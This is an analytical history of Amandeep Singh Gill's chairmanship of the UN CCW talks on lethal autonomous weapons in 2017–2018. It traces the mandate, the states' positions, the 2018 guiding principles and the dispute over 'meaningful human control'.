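# Amandeep Singh Gill's chairmanship of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2017–2018

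## The talks that Gill was appointed to chair

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat who chaired the first formal United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, in 2017 and 2018. The talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty limiting weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. The treaty's member states appointed Gill in December 2016, when he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva for arms control negotiations. He led three one-week sessions, in November 2017, April 2018 and August 2018, before a diplomat from North Macedonia took over.

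States did not agree on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon before or during Gill's chairmanship. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings* (Evans, 2018) sets out one common starting point from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". Participants in the talks called selecting and attacking targets the weapon's "critical functions". The ICRC counts some defensive guns on ships and at fixed sites on land as autonomous weapons already in use, so a definition could cover existing weapons, and states disagreed about whether it should.

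### From informal meetings to a formal group

States concluded the CCW in October 1980. Its main text is a framework, and the bans and limits are in protocols that states add one at a time. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by wars. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. The laser protocol of 1995 became the campaigners' favourite precedent because states outlawed those weapons before anyone had fully developed them.

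In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to begin discussing autonomous weapons, less than a year after non-governmental groups had formed a coalition to press for a ban. That coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), called such a consensus decision "a rare feat in today's traditional disarmament diplomacy". In the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, explained that the CCW appeals to governments because it can add new protocols and any single party can block a decision, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority.

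Three informal meetings of experts followed, one each spring from 2014 to 2016. France chaired the first and Michael Biontino, a German ambassador, the next two. Attendance rose from 87 states to 90 and then 94. The chairs reported in their own names, so nobody had to negotiate the text. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, participants at the last meeting could also agree by consensus on recommendations for the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, the larger meeting that the parties hold every five years. They recommended a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

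The Review Conference met from 12 to 16 December 2016 under a Pakistani president, Tehmina Janjua. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties, by then 123, created the Group, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and named Gill as its chair in a single decision. Kane attributes the choice of India to rotation. After two Western European chairs, the Non-Aligned states (a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, India among them) argued that it was their turn. If she is right, the post was assigned first to the bloc and then to India, so the appointment alone is little evidence of what India wanted from the talks.

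### The mandate, the consensus rule and the chair

The Group was open to every party to the CCW, whereas expert groups elsewhere in the UN often consist of a few selected governments. Other states, international organisations and registered non-governmental groups could also attend. The Group's subject was "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", within the objectives and purposes of the convention.

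*The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Davis and Verbruggen's chapter in the 2018 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists two main topics for the Group: identifying the characteristics of these weapons, with a working definition, and applying international law to them, above all international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). It then lists human rights law, responsibility and accountability, ethics, regional and global stability, the threshold for going to war, arms races, proliferation (including to armed groups) and cyber risks. The parties asked the Group to examine these topics and report, but not to negotiate. Earlier CCW expert groups had produced protocols, but only after the parties gave them a new mandate.

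Every stage of that route required consensus. When the parties renewed the Group in November 2017, they instructed it in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". A state that wanted a treaty needed the Group to recommend negotiations without any party objecting, then the annual meeting of all the parties to accept the recommendation on the same terms, and finally consensus on the text of the protocol itself. A single government could stop the process at any of these points. The campaigners' newsletter, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 8*, calls the practice "consensus-as-unanimity". Opponents of new law had good reason to keep the subject in Geneva, and in her Carnegie Council paper Kane expected them to resist any move to the General Assembly, where they could lose a vote.

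Within these limits, the chair still had much to decide. Gill proposed the programme of work and, before the first session, wrote a paper setting the questions for debate. Earlier meetings had stalled over definitions, so he steered the Group away from them and organised the 2017 session into panels on technology, military effects, and law and ethics, with another on questions common to all these subjects.

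Gill also invited the panellists, and delegates noticed whom a chair invited. Kane thought that the April 2018 panel mirrored the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This was true of four of its five experts, who came from universities in Hong Kong, Britain, the United States and Russia, but the fifth taught in Belgium. She also said that Gill's account of the week covered the experts' views at length but the delegations' positions only sparsely.

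Gill's greatest power as chair was probably writing the first draft of each report, because states then argued over his wording and his selection of points. In 2017 he tabled one draft on the Thursday and an amended one on the Friday, and the Group adopted the result at about seven that evening. In August 2018 the negotiations took two days and ran late into the night. With each report he also issued a summary of the discussion, on his own responsibility and without needing any state's approval.

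The parties, not Gill, set the mandate and paid (or failed to pay) for the meetings, and the Group as a whole adopted the report. The programme of work was also a proposal until delegates accepted it. When Gill's successor opened the 2019 session, the Group faced a strong proposal for two amendments to its plan of work, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019).

Kane thought the choice of the next chair "crucial", given "the difference in approach and activism between Germany and India". She noted that Germany had appointed "friends of the chair", delegates who share the work of consultation, and suggested that Gill do the same. Her view deserves weight because she had run the UN's disarmament work. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Gill, who had to get every party to accept a common text, while Biontino chaired informal meetings and could report largely in his own name.

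### Cancelled sessions and moving dates

Funding problems disrupted the Group's work before it first met. The parties had planned two sessions for 2017. The first was to be held on 24–28 April if the funds were in place by 1 March, or otherwise on 21–25 August, and the second on 13–17 November. New UN accounting rules required the money for a meeting to be available 90 days ahead, so unpaid dues, which had been a nuisance under the old practice, could now stop a meeting for everybody.

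The British ambassador Matthew Rowland, who presided over the CCW in 2017, postponed the April session to August and then cancelled it. Brazil owed the vast majority of the CCW's debts and had paid nothing since 2010. On 21 August, when the postponed session should have opened, 116 experts from the robotics and artificial intelligence industry published a letter urging states to redouble their efforts. Brazil paid later in the year, after an appeal from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the November session could go ahead. Brazil's delegation called for a ban on the opening day. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2017) gives the fullest account of these events. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign.

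Eighty-six countries took part in that session, the only one of 2017. It came a year and a half after the last informal meeting, and the Campaign spoke of a "lost year", but Gill had no control over the delay.

On 24 November 2017 the parties agreed that the Group would meet for another ten days in 2018. They kept Gill as chair "without prejudice to the principle of geographical rotation", which meant that the next chair could come from another region. The Campaign had wanted at least four weeks of meetings, but few governments argued for more than two, mainly because of the cost.

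In late December, four CCW officeholders, from Latvia, India, France and Iraq, told states that the first session would move from April to 19–23 February. The Campaign had been pressing for an earlier start. On 11 January, after checks on rooms and finances, Gill announced that the original dates would stand. The Group met on 9–13 April, with 84 countries present, and again on 27–31 August, when ICT4Peace (2018), a Swiss-based foundation, counted more than 82 countries.

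Gill's term ended with the 2018 mandate. That November the parties chose Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, the chargé d'affaires of what is now North Macedonia, to chair the Group in 2019. They also cut its meeting time from ten days to seven. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen report in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* that Russia insisted on the cut.

### Where the states stood

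The Campaign kept a list of the states that supported a ban. Pakistan was the first, in May 2013. The list had 14 states by April 2016 and grew to 19 when five Latin American states joined during the week of the Review Conference. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda brought the total to 22 in November 2017, and Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti brought it to 26 in April 2018. By November 2018 it had reached 28.

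The 28 states included China, which wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. China also defined them so narrowly (as weapons that nobody can stop once they are active, for example) that few real systems would qualify. Three of the other states, Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe, had not joined the CCW, so they could speak at the talks but had no part in the decisions.

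A wider group of states wanted some kind of new law, but not necessarily a complete ban. In May 2018, *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) listed 32 such states: the 26 supporters of a ban plus Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Zambia. The Non-Aligned Movement had gone further as a bloc. Venezuela, speaking for it in November 2017, urged states to start negotiating, and a working paper of March 2018 called for a legally binding instrument with both "prohibitions and regulations".

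The Campaign concluded from the bloc's position that most of the world's states now favoured new law. That reading is generous, because a government can let a group statement pass without intending to fight for it, and the Campaign itself was still asking members of the bloc to confirm the position individually. India was not among the 32 or the declared opponents.

The opponents Wareham listed were Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. Their positions differed. In April 2018 France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States explicitly rejected negotiations on new law. By the end of that year Boulanin and colleagues found Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States inclined towards no new measure, on the ground that existing humanitarian law already applied in full and that anything more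 would be premature.

France and Germany opposed a treaty for the time being. Their paper for the November 2017 session instead proposed a non-binding political declaration and a code of conduct. The declaration would affirm that humans must keep control over the use of force and remain accountable for it, and would provide for some transparency and a review of the technology. The two governments presented the plan as a compromise that would show early agreement and leave time for deeper discussion. Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and the European Union favoured it. France and Germany also argued that weapons that do not exist cannot yet be prohibited, but several Non-Aligned states were not persuaded and pointed to the ban on blinding lasers.

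Some supporters of a ban were prepared to accept a declaration as an interim compromise, provided that it led clearly and soon to binding rules, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons concludes its work for 2017* (2017). Opponents feared that a declaration would lead to such rules, and the United States told the Group in November 2017 that it supported neither a legally binding agreement nor a political one at that time.

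## The chair's summaries and the guiding principles of 2018

Governments this far apart were unlikely to agree on much text, so Gill began the first session with questions. In a three-page "food-for-thought" paper, he asked what the technology could do and what it meant for armed forces, law and ethics. Both governments and academics could respond. Bode and Huelss (2017) addressed the paper's questions on military effects in a policy brief, *The Implications of Emerging Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Nine states submitted their own papers, including Russia and the United States for the first time.

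Wareham counted sixteen delegations in the discussion Gill held on his paper. They mostly restated known positions for or against a ban. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a daily report in the campaigners' newsletter, Acheson (2017) still found the format helpful because delegations could respond to each other's proposals.

### The panels and the report of 2017

Gill wanted the technology panel to discuss emerging technologies in general, but the panellists and several delegations, including Brazil, France and Russia, kept returning to weapons. Two experts said governments could verify a ban with industry's cooperation, much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind said the company supported a ban. Acheson (2017), in *Confronting reality*, concluded from the panel that engineers were close to building autonomous weapons but could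 not code the human judgement needed to control them.

The next day a speaker on the military panel claimed that autonomous weapons would reduce harm to civilians, and Egypt and Sierra Leone questioned this. That afternoon, on the law and ethics panel, Marie-Helen Parizeau presented the findings of a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science, which held that people cannot delegate the moral responsibility for taking a life to a machine. As Acheson (2017) noted in *Losing control*, the military experts were generally keener on the weapons than the other panellists. The choice of panellists therefore affected how much delegates heard about benefits, which became one of the hardest points in the drafting of August 2018.

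The report the Group adopted that Friday contained early versions of several later principles. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the Group agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, that states remain responsible for deploying new weapons in armed conflict, and that its work should not hamper civilian research. In 2018 the Group changed the second point to refer to "human responsibility", which can cover individual commanders and developers as well as governments.

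Delegations negotiated hardest over the tasks for 2018. They agreed to describe the weapons, examine how people and machines interact in developing and using them, and identify possible policy options without prejudging the outcome. Most states complained that the draft lacked ambition and urgency. According to Wareham, Gill said he shared the disappointment "from a national perspective" but argued that it could sharpen the next year's discussion.

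### Four approaches, a slide and a table of words

Before the April session Gill's team circulated compilations of what governments had said so far. He then had to organise a debate about weapons that nobody had defined. In the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) (GGE on LAWS is the Group's official abbreviation), he set out four ways of describing them:

- The separative approach sorts characteristics into those with no bearing on the CCW's purposes, which the Group sets aside, and those that definitely matter.
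- The cumulative approach puts every proposed characteristic on a master list, from physical performance to reliability, and then tests each one against technical, legal-humanitarian or political-security criteria.
- The accountability approach leaves levels of autonomy aside. It asks which functions and decisions people hand over to the machine, in what setting, and how states and individuals remain answerable.
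- The purpose-oriented and effect-based approach starts from the consequences that states want or fear.

The choice affects how one would judge, for example, a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. On a cumulative list, it could look highly autonomous because it detects and engages targets by itself. It looks much less troubling under the accountability approach, because a crew switches it on for a narrow task and a commander is responsible for it. The fourth approach would consider its main effect, which is to destroy missiles.

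The Group never formally chose among the four. By August the list of suggested descriptions had grown from five to nine. One was close to the ICRC's definition. Another was far more demanding, requiring a machine to understand a commander's broader intent and choose its own course of action.

The text that all parties accepted that month, in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), comes closest to the accountability approach. The Group noted that technical characteristics alone may not be enough, and that it needed to focus on the human element to address responsibility. The definition was still unsettled years later. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group provisionally characterised an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention,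 but delegations had agreed that no point was final until all of them were.

Gill's best-known device was the "sunrise slide", a diagram of the points at which people can influence a weapon. The April version had four: research and development; testing and evaluation; deployment, command and control; and use, including the ability to abort. Some delegations wanted to add a stage before these and one after. The August version numbered the stages from 0 to 5, beginning with political direction before development and ending with an assessment after use. It also indicated that national rules could cover every stage, while international or industry regulation might cover only some.

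The slide widened a debate that had often focused on whether a human is "in the loop" at the moment of firing. Widening it made some sense, because an operator can override a weapon only if its designers built in the means and the armed forces trained somebody to use them. But people can pay plenty of attention to a weapon in its early stages and none after launch.

A presenter told delegates about an anti-tank artillery round that had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The crew selects an area, and the round releases two munitions whose heat and radar sensors scan a patch 200 metres across. The munitions strike if they detect a target and otherwise destroy themselves, and nobody can call them back. The presenter argued that the round's precision gave it a smaller footprint than a conventional explosive warhead.

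In his August summary, Gill responded to the worry that spreading control over several stages would dilute responsibility. He wrote that it does not, because accountability applies at every stage. This addresses who is accountable for an attack, but not whether someone must be able to stop one, which was the campaigners' main concern.

For the dispute over words Gill listed the rival terms and left the choice open:

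| Place in the phrase | Terms on Gill's list |
|---|---|
| Opening verb | ensuring, exerting, maintaining, preserving |
| Qualifier before "human" | appropriate, meaningful, minimum indispensable extent of, minimum level of, substantive, sufficient |
| Noun after "human" | control, decision, involvement, judgment, participation, responsibility, supervision, validation |

Taking one term from each row gives 192 possible phrases, and some of them were tied to policy positions. Supporters of a treaty wanted "meaningful human control". *Effectuating our intention* (Acheson, 2018) reports that the United States called that concept "divisive" and preferred to speak of human judgment. The United States held that machines should help carry out the intention of commanders and operators, and that the appropriate level of human involvement varies with the weapon and the setting.

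On the last day of the April meeting, Gill asked whether existing law was flexible enough, whether states needed new law or a politically binding code, and whether the issue had to mature first. He closed by pointing to "common building blocks" that would be useful whichever option states chose. He added that the human element had emerged as a central consideration "regardless of how it is worded".

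### Drafting the principles in August

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists four versions of the conclusions, dated 29, 30 and 31 August and 1 September. The principles came out of this drafting. Few delegations seem to have expected to negotiate them. Acheson's *Mind the downward spiral* (2018) describes confusion on Friday 31 August, as governments slowly realised that they were about to accept text that could affect later talks. According to ICT4Peace, the meeting ran eight hours over and ended at 1:10 on Saturday morning.

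Acheson blamed Gill for part of the delay, because his draft contained terms new to delegations: "human agency", "intelligent autonomous systems" and a "technology lighthouse mechanism", which "not a single delegation understood". The complaint is only partly fair. "Intelligent autonomous systems" was already in the 2017 conclusions, and Gill's April summary had used the phrase "lighthouse function", meaning a way to watch for relevant developments in technology, to describe part of the Franco-German proposal for a political declaration. But he had given delegations little reason to expect a "mechanism", and neither that term nor "human agency" is in the conclusions the Group adopted. "Intelligent autonomous systems" survived in one of the principles in a similar form, as "intelligent autonomous technologies".

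States disagreed on substance over the benefits of autonomous weapons. Gill's draft suggested that the weapons might help armed forces comply with international law. Australia asked him to elaborate on the point, and the United States also favoured it. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept principles that referred to benefits. The adopted principles do not use the word, but principle (g) keeps most of the idea the United States favoured. It asks states to consider using the technologies "in upholding compliance" with humanitarian law and other obligations.

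Austria and Costa Rica wanted the conclusions to mention both ethics and human rights, while Russia and the United States argued that human rights law did not necessarily apply to these weapons. The opening paragraph of the agreed conclusions refers to "relevant ethical perspectives", the UN Charter and humanitarian law. The conclusions do not mention human rights law, which the parties had put on the Group's list of topics in 2016, though the phrase "other applicable international legal obligations" may cover it.

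### The ten principles

The Group titled the list "Possible Guiding Principles" and affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A government could therefore accept all ten and still argue for or against a treaty.

Two of the principles restate existing law. Under (a), humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons, including the potential development and use of lethal autonomous ones. Under (d), whoever studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty is almost the same as the one in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. But (d) opens with "in accordance with States' obligations", so a state that has not joined the protocol could plausibly say it had accepted no new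 obligation.

The reviews are difficult to carry out, and principle (d) leaves governments to decide when and how to do them. Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the August panel that states have to decide when a modified system needs a review, which criteria to apply, how to organise the assessment and what to do about uncertainty. Delegates had already asked in April whether a weapon that keeps learning would need a new review each time it changed.

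Three principles keep responsibility with people. Under (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle, which matches the sunrise slide. In (c), the Group required accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Under (h), policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology (treat it as a person).

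One of Gill's edits shows what (h) means in practice. In April he wrote that a weapons system "must possess the capability of distinction and proportionality", which makes it sound as if the machine itself obeys the law. By August he had removed that sentence but kept the point that armed forces must be able to use the system lawfully.

Under principle (e), developers and buyers should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risks of terrorist acquisition and proliferation. Under (f), risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. Principle (i) holds that neither the talks nor any resulting policy should hamper progress in peaceful uses of the technology or access to them. In (j) the Group called the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the issue. By using "an" rather than "the", it did not rule out other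 forums.

The principles vary in how strongly they are worded. Only (b), (c) and (d) use "must", and in (c) and (d) the Group tied the duty to existing international law. The safeguards all use "should", and under (e) states need only consider them. Principle (b) is therefore the strongest statement on the list that does not expressly rely on existing obligations, and it concerns responsibility, which is a weaker requirement than control.

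### What happened to "meaningful human control"

Gill attached his summary of both 2018 sessions to the report as Annex III. In it he wrote that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept" for advancing the discussions. His April summary had no such sentence. He also softened a legal point. In April he recorded a view that terms such as human control "did not create an obligation" under humanitarian law, but by August he wrote instead that the law did not expressly foresee them.

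None of the principles requires human control over the selection and attack of targets. The chain of "command and control" in (c) refers to military organisation, and a commander could head that chain while a weapon chose its own target. Elsewhere in the agreed conclusions, the Group went slightly further, saying that responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation if the law made this necessary, but only "to the extent possible or feasible".

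The proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile allows a closer comparison because it appears in both parts of the document. The three governments wanted the parties to set up a group to negotiate "a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". Gill reproduced their wording in Annex III. In paragraph 28 of the agreed report, where the Group listed the policy options, it described the proposed instrument as one "to ensure human control over the critical functions". The paragraph omits the word "meaningful", even though it only describes what some states had proposed and commits nobody to it.

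The United States disliked the phrase, so an American objection is a likely explanation, though a drafter may simply have been abbreviating. Gill could quote the three governments in full because the annex was his responsibility, whereas paragraph 28 had to be acceptable to every delegation.

Annex III is therefore evidence of what Gill heard and how he weighed it. "Generally", "many" and "some" are his own estimates of support, and he rarely named the states concerned. The "core concept" sentence is not the Group's agreed view. A few paragraphs after it, Gill wrote that many delegations thought human control necessary for compliance with the law, while some saw difficulties with the notion. Nor do the principles show that few states wanted control, since a handful of objectors could keep it out. Neither text is a treaty or binds any state.

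The agreed recommendation followed the same pattern. Germany had proposed that the Group spend 2019 "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document", a milder step than negotiation, but the Group recommended another ten days of talks under the existing mandate.

### Objections to the wording, and adoption in 2019

The principles on accountability have drawn the most precise criticism. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, argues that affirming accountability is not enough without a mechanism for assigning it. Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, likewise accept that states have agreed machines cannot be held accountable, and ask how accountability would work in practice. They think negotiators can learn from how international law already ascribes responsibility for violations.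 This partly defends the principles, because the Group had pointed to a body of law that later negotiators could develop. But principles (b) and (c) do not specify whether a prosecutor should pursue the programmer, the commander or the operator.

Campaigners had broader objections. Human Rights Watch regards further guiding principles, and any other measure short of new law, as "completely insufficient". Acheson worried that governments could later use such a text to limit discussion. Gill gave a partial reply in his summary, where he wrote that delegations valued the principles as an "early harvest" that they could update as work progressed and that could help people working on the technology outside the CCW.

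In 2019 the Group added one principle to the list. Gill's successor, Gjorgjinski, had first arranged his draft conclusions as sub-points under each principle and then offered some of them as possible new principles. As Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* describes it, the added principle is that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with applicable international law, above all humanitarian law. Opponents of the term "control" could accept "interaction". In his summary, an addendum to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), Gjorgjinski recorded that delegations still had no shared understanding of human control.

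The meeting of the parties adopted the eleven principles in November 2019. The principle on the CCW as an appropriate framework moved from (j) to (k), but its wording didn't change. Four of the five items on the 2019 agenda had been on Gill's agenda in 2018, before the principles existed, so SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, gives the principles too much credit when it says they prompted all five. The fifth item, on challenges to humanitarian law, was new, and Gjorgjinski took it from the paragraph that introduces the principles.

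## Whether the gradual approach helped or delayed new rules

When Gill's term ended, the Group had ten principles and no mandate to negotiate. Gill thought states could build on that result. Campaigners thought governments were wasting time while armies and companies developed the weapons. Several governments wanted only further discussion.

### Gill's case for patience

Before the talks began, Gill argued for a slow start. On the Friday before the first session, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted him as saying that it would be "very easy to just legislate a ban" but that "rushing ahead in a very complex subject is not wise". He thought governments already agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions about life and death, but he said they differed over how human control should work in practice.

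A week later, at the end of the session, he answered complaints about the pace. AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017) quotes him telling reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world" and warning against "emotionalising or dramatising this issue". He made a similar point in an August 2018 interview with The Verge, *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots*. He said fear was a bad basis for policy, but he didn't think it helped to be "cavalier about the risk either".

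He also told the interviewer that a treaty that ignored national rules and industry practice would probably fail, but that international, national and industry rules could manage some of the risks if they developed together. He wanted policies that states would not have to rewrite whenever the technology changed. He gave the example of a defence system that the United States had deployed in Iraq, which responds automatically to incoming rockets and mortar shells under some human control. Delegates had discussed how meaningful that control was, and Gill found this discussion more useful than talk of Terminators.

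Gill gave his fullest defence of the gradual approach in *The Role of the United Nations in Addressing Emerging Technologies*, published in the UN's magazine in December 2018, after he had moved to a UN panel on digital cooperation. He wrote that multilateral forums require "the patient build-up of common ground and consensus". He valued the CCW because every country with established or emerging capabilities in artificial intelligence had joined it, and he named eleven, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States. By this reasoning, a slow agreement among these governments is worth more than a quick ban that they don't join.

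Gill did not present the work as finished. He wrote that the agreement that humanitarian law applies was "an important early assurance", but that it had not settled whether states needed further law. The 2018 report offered four policy options, one of them legally binding, and he thought states could develop any of the four from the principles and the "building blocks" beneath them. He also wrote that the sunrise slide had helped delegates see what they would need to do to ensure "meaningful human oversight and control", although the principles avoid the word "meaningful".

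Gill told The Verge that, as chair, he had no view on which option states should choose. His remarks in November 2017 were less neutral. He never ruled out a ban, but its timing was in dispute, and he sided with the governments that wanted to wait.

### The campaigners' complaints and thanks

On the third day of the first session, a speaker for Human Rights Watch told delegates that the CCW "is failing" and that the week's work was "treading water at best". The speaker asked when the CCW would move "from talk shop or graduate seminar to action", and objected that governments were questioning academics instead of deliberating among themselves.

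The same speaker accepted Gill's argument about several levels but used it to criticise the talks. The Campaign had worked at every level since 2013. Thousands of scientists and engineers had called for a ban, and legislators in many countries had taken up the issue, so only the international talks were lagging. Human Rights Watch wanted a negotiating mandate at the end of 2018 and a sixth CCW protocol by the end of 2019. It opposed codes of conduct and political declarations because they seemed to assume that armies would acquire the weapons, and because they would delay a ban.

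Wareham also thanked Gill for chairing the session and engaging with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots when she delivered its *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2017) on 23 November. She then called the lack of ambition unwelcome and said that another year developing "options" made little sense when "the options are clear". Diplomats routinely thank the chair, so her thanks are weak evidence of approval. But most of her complaints were about what governments had been willing to accept, and only her criticism of the expert panels concerned a choice that was plainly Gill's.

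On 17 November, Gill responded to the complaints about ambition by telling delegates that he shared their disappointment "from a national perspective". The same day, he told reporters that he was "very happy with the start we made". The two remarks are compatible if he made the first as India's ambassador and the second as chair. Wareham, who recorded the first, did not report what India found disappointing in the draft.

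Pressure also came from the ICRC, which had not called for a ban. Kathleen Lawand, the head of its arms unit, told AFP that action to set limits was "urgently needed". Campaigners acknowledged some progress. Before the August 2018 session, in *UN seeks to retain human control over force*, the Campaign described "widespread agreement" on the need to keep some form of human control.

When that session opened, Gill and the campaigners still judged progress differently. Gill said that states were close to agreeing on guiding principles and that this was "not an insignificant outcome" (Keaten, 2018, *Experts assemble for UN-hosted meeting on 'killer robots'*). Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, told reporters the same day that with 26 governments now calling for a ban, "logic would dictate" a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

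### States that wanted only discussion

Governments that opposed new rules had their own reasons for going slowly. Acheson reported that in November 2017, Finland, Israel, Sweden, Britain and the United States thought national weapons reviews were the best way to deal with autonomous weapons. Israel pointed to the weapons' "futuristic nature" and wanted a careful, incremental approach, while Russia favoured "little steps". Israel and the United States also expected the weapons to reduce harm to civilians and risks to their own troops.

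In August 2018, some opponents of new rules still argued that states had no shared understanding of human control or of the weapons themselves, according to Surber's *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). She wrote that Russia insisted on its own definition.

Like Gill's argument, this one puts understanding before rules. But Gill expected states to build on that understanding, and these governments had not promised to. Acheson noticed that Britain thought a ban premature until states had defined the weapons, while Israel thought it too early to define them. In talks run by consensus, a government could therefore hold up new rules indefinitely by saying that it did not yet understand the subject well enough. Egypt answered that states had banned blinding lasers without first agreeing on a definition. Gill never said how much shared understanding would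 be enough, which seems the weakest part of his case.

### Whether the broad agenda informed the talks

Wareham warned before the first session that there was "a risk in going too broad". Two days into the session, Noel Sharkey made the same complaint for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a founding member of the Campaign. He thanked Gill for his preparations but said that delegates should be discussing human control of weapons, not artificial intelligence in general (ICRAC, 2017). He said that researchers had spent thirty years studying how people supervise computers, but that he had never heard anyone mention their work in the talks.

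Some governments that were sympathetic to new law still wanted a wide discussion. According to Wareham, Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to limiting the talks to future technologies, since existing systems with some autonomy could also be instructive. But Brazil disagreed with the Netherlands, which had argued that a ban was unnecessary as long as people kept meaningful control in the "wider loop" around a weapon. Brazil replied that the wider loop could help establish who was responsible for an attack, but that the weapon's legality depended on control in the "inner loop". The same objection applies to the sunrise slide.

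Richard Moyes developed the criticism in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. He thought the principles' reference to a weapon's whole life cycle added little, because it did not address how autonomy can separate accountability from responsibility. For example, if an army authorises a system to attack with very wide discretion, the commander may be formally accountable for the result without being reasonably responsible for it.

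Moyes was harsher about the principle protecting civilian technology. He called the idea that mere discussions in Geneva could hamper progress "wildly out of step with reality" and wrote that the ban on blinding lasers had not affected civilian lasers. But he accepted that states might reasonably worry about losing access to technologies with both civilian and military uses.

Surber's report also raises doubts about how much the delegates had learned from an approach meant to inform them. On the Thursday of the last session under Gill, a group called Conscious Coders held a side event on the technical aspects and risks of artificial intelligence. Government representatives welcomed it and said the debate had lacked such a clear overview. Surber also found too few people from the technology sector in the debate, and no attempt to distinguish between autonomy on land, in the air and under water.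 But she blamed both supporters of a ban and those who wanted more discussion for "monologues that do not intersect".

Later events give more support to the broad agenda. On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted, by consensus, a set of elements for a possible instrument. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who had chaired it since 2024, presented them the following week, and an automatic transcript of his speech appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements cover human judgement and control, accountability, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. The agreed description of the weapons also centres on identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by an operator, so the life cycle had not displaced the critical functions. But eight years of work by other chairs and delegations separate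 the two texts, so Gill can claim only a small part of the credit.

The wide discussion at Gill's first session, in November 2017, also identified a real difficulty that states had still not resolved nearly nine years later. Switzerland asked what happens when an army connects an autonomous weapon to a network of existing systems, which may never have had a legal review because nobody considered them weapons. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog, Aurel Sari asked nearly the same question about the new description. An earlier draft covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final text covers any that are "operating together" with it. Sari argued that, on a literal reading, a sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon could count as part of it and need a review. He called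 the report a "significant diplomatic breakthrough" and the description a "mixed success".

### Whether the principles became a substitute for a treaty

The wording of the principles implies that the process would continue. As Moyes pointed out, their introduction refers to the Group's "continued work", and two of them give guidance for "potential policy measures" still to come. But he worried about how governments used them. In 2019 France and Germany presented the eleven principles as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal grouping of states they had launched. This allowed them to argue that they had delivered the declaration they had been promising, although the content was the same.

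They delivered less than they had proposed in 2017, because the principles do not require human control over the use of force. However, the Alliance's declaration did not treat the list as complete. It called on states to elaborate and expand the principles and to develop "an effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework", though such a framework need not be law.

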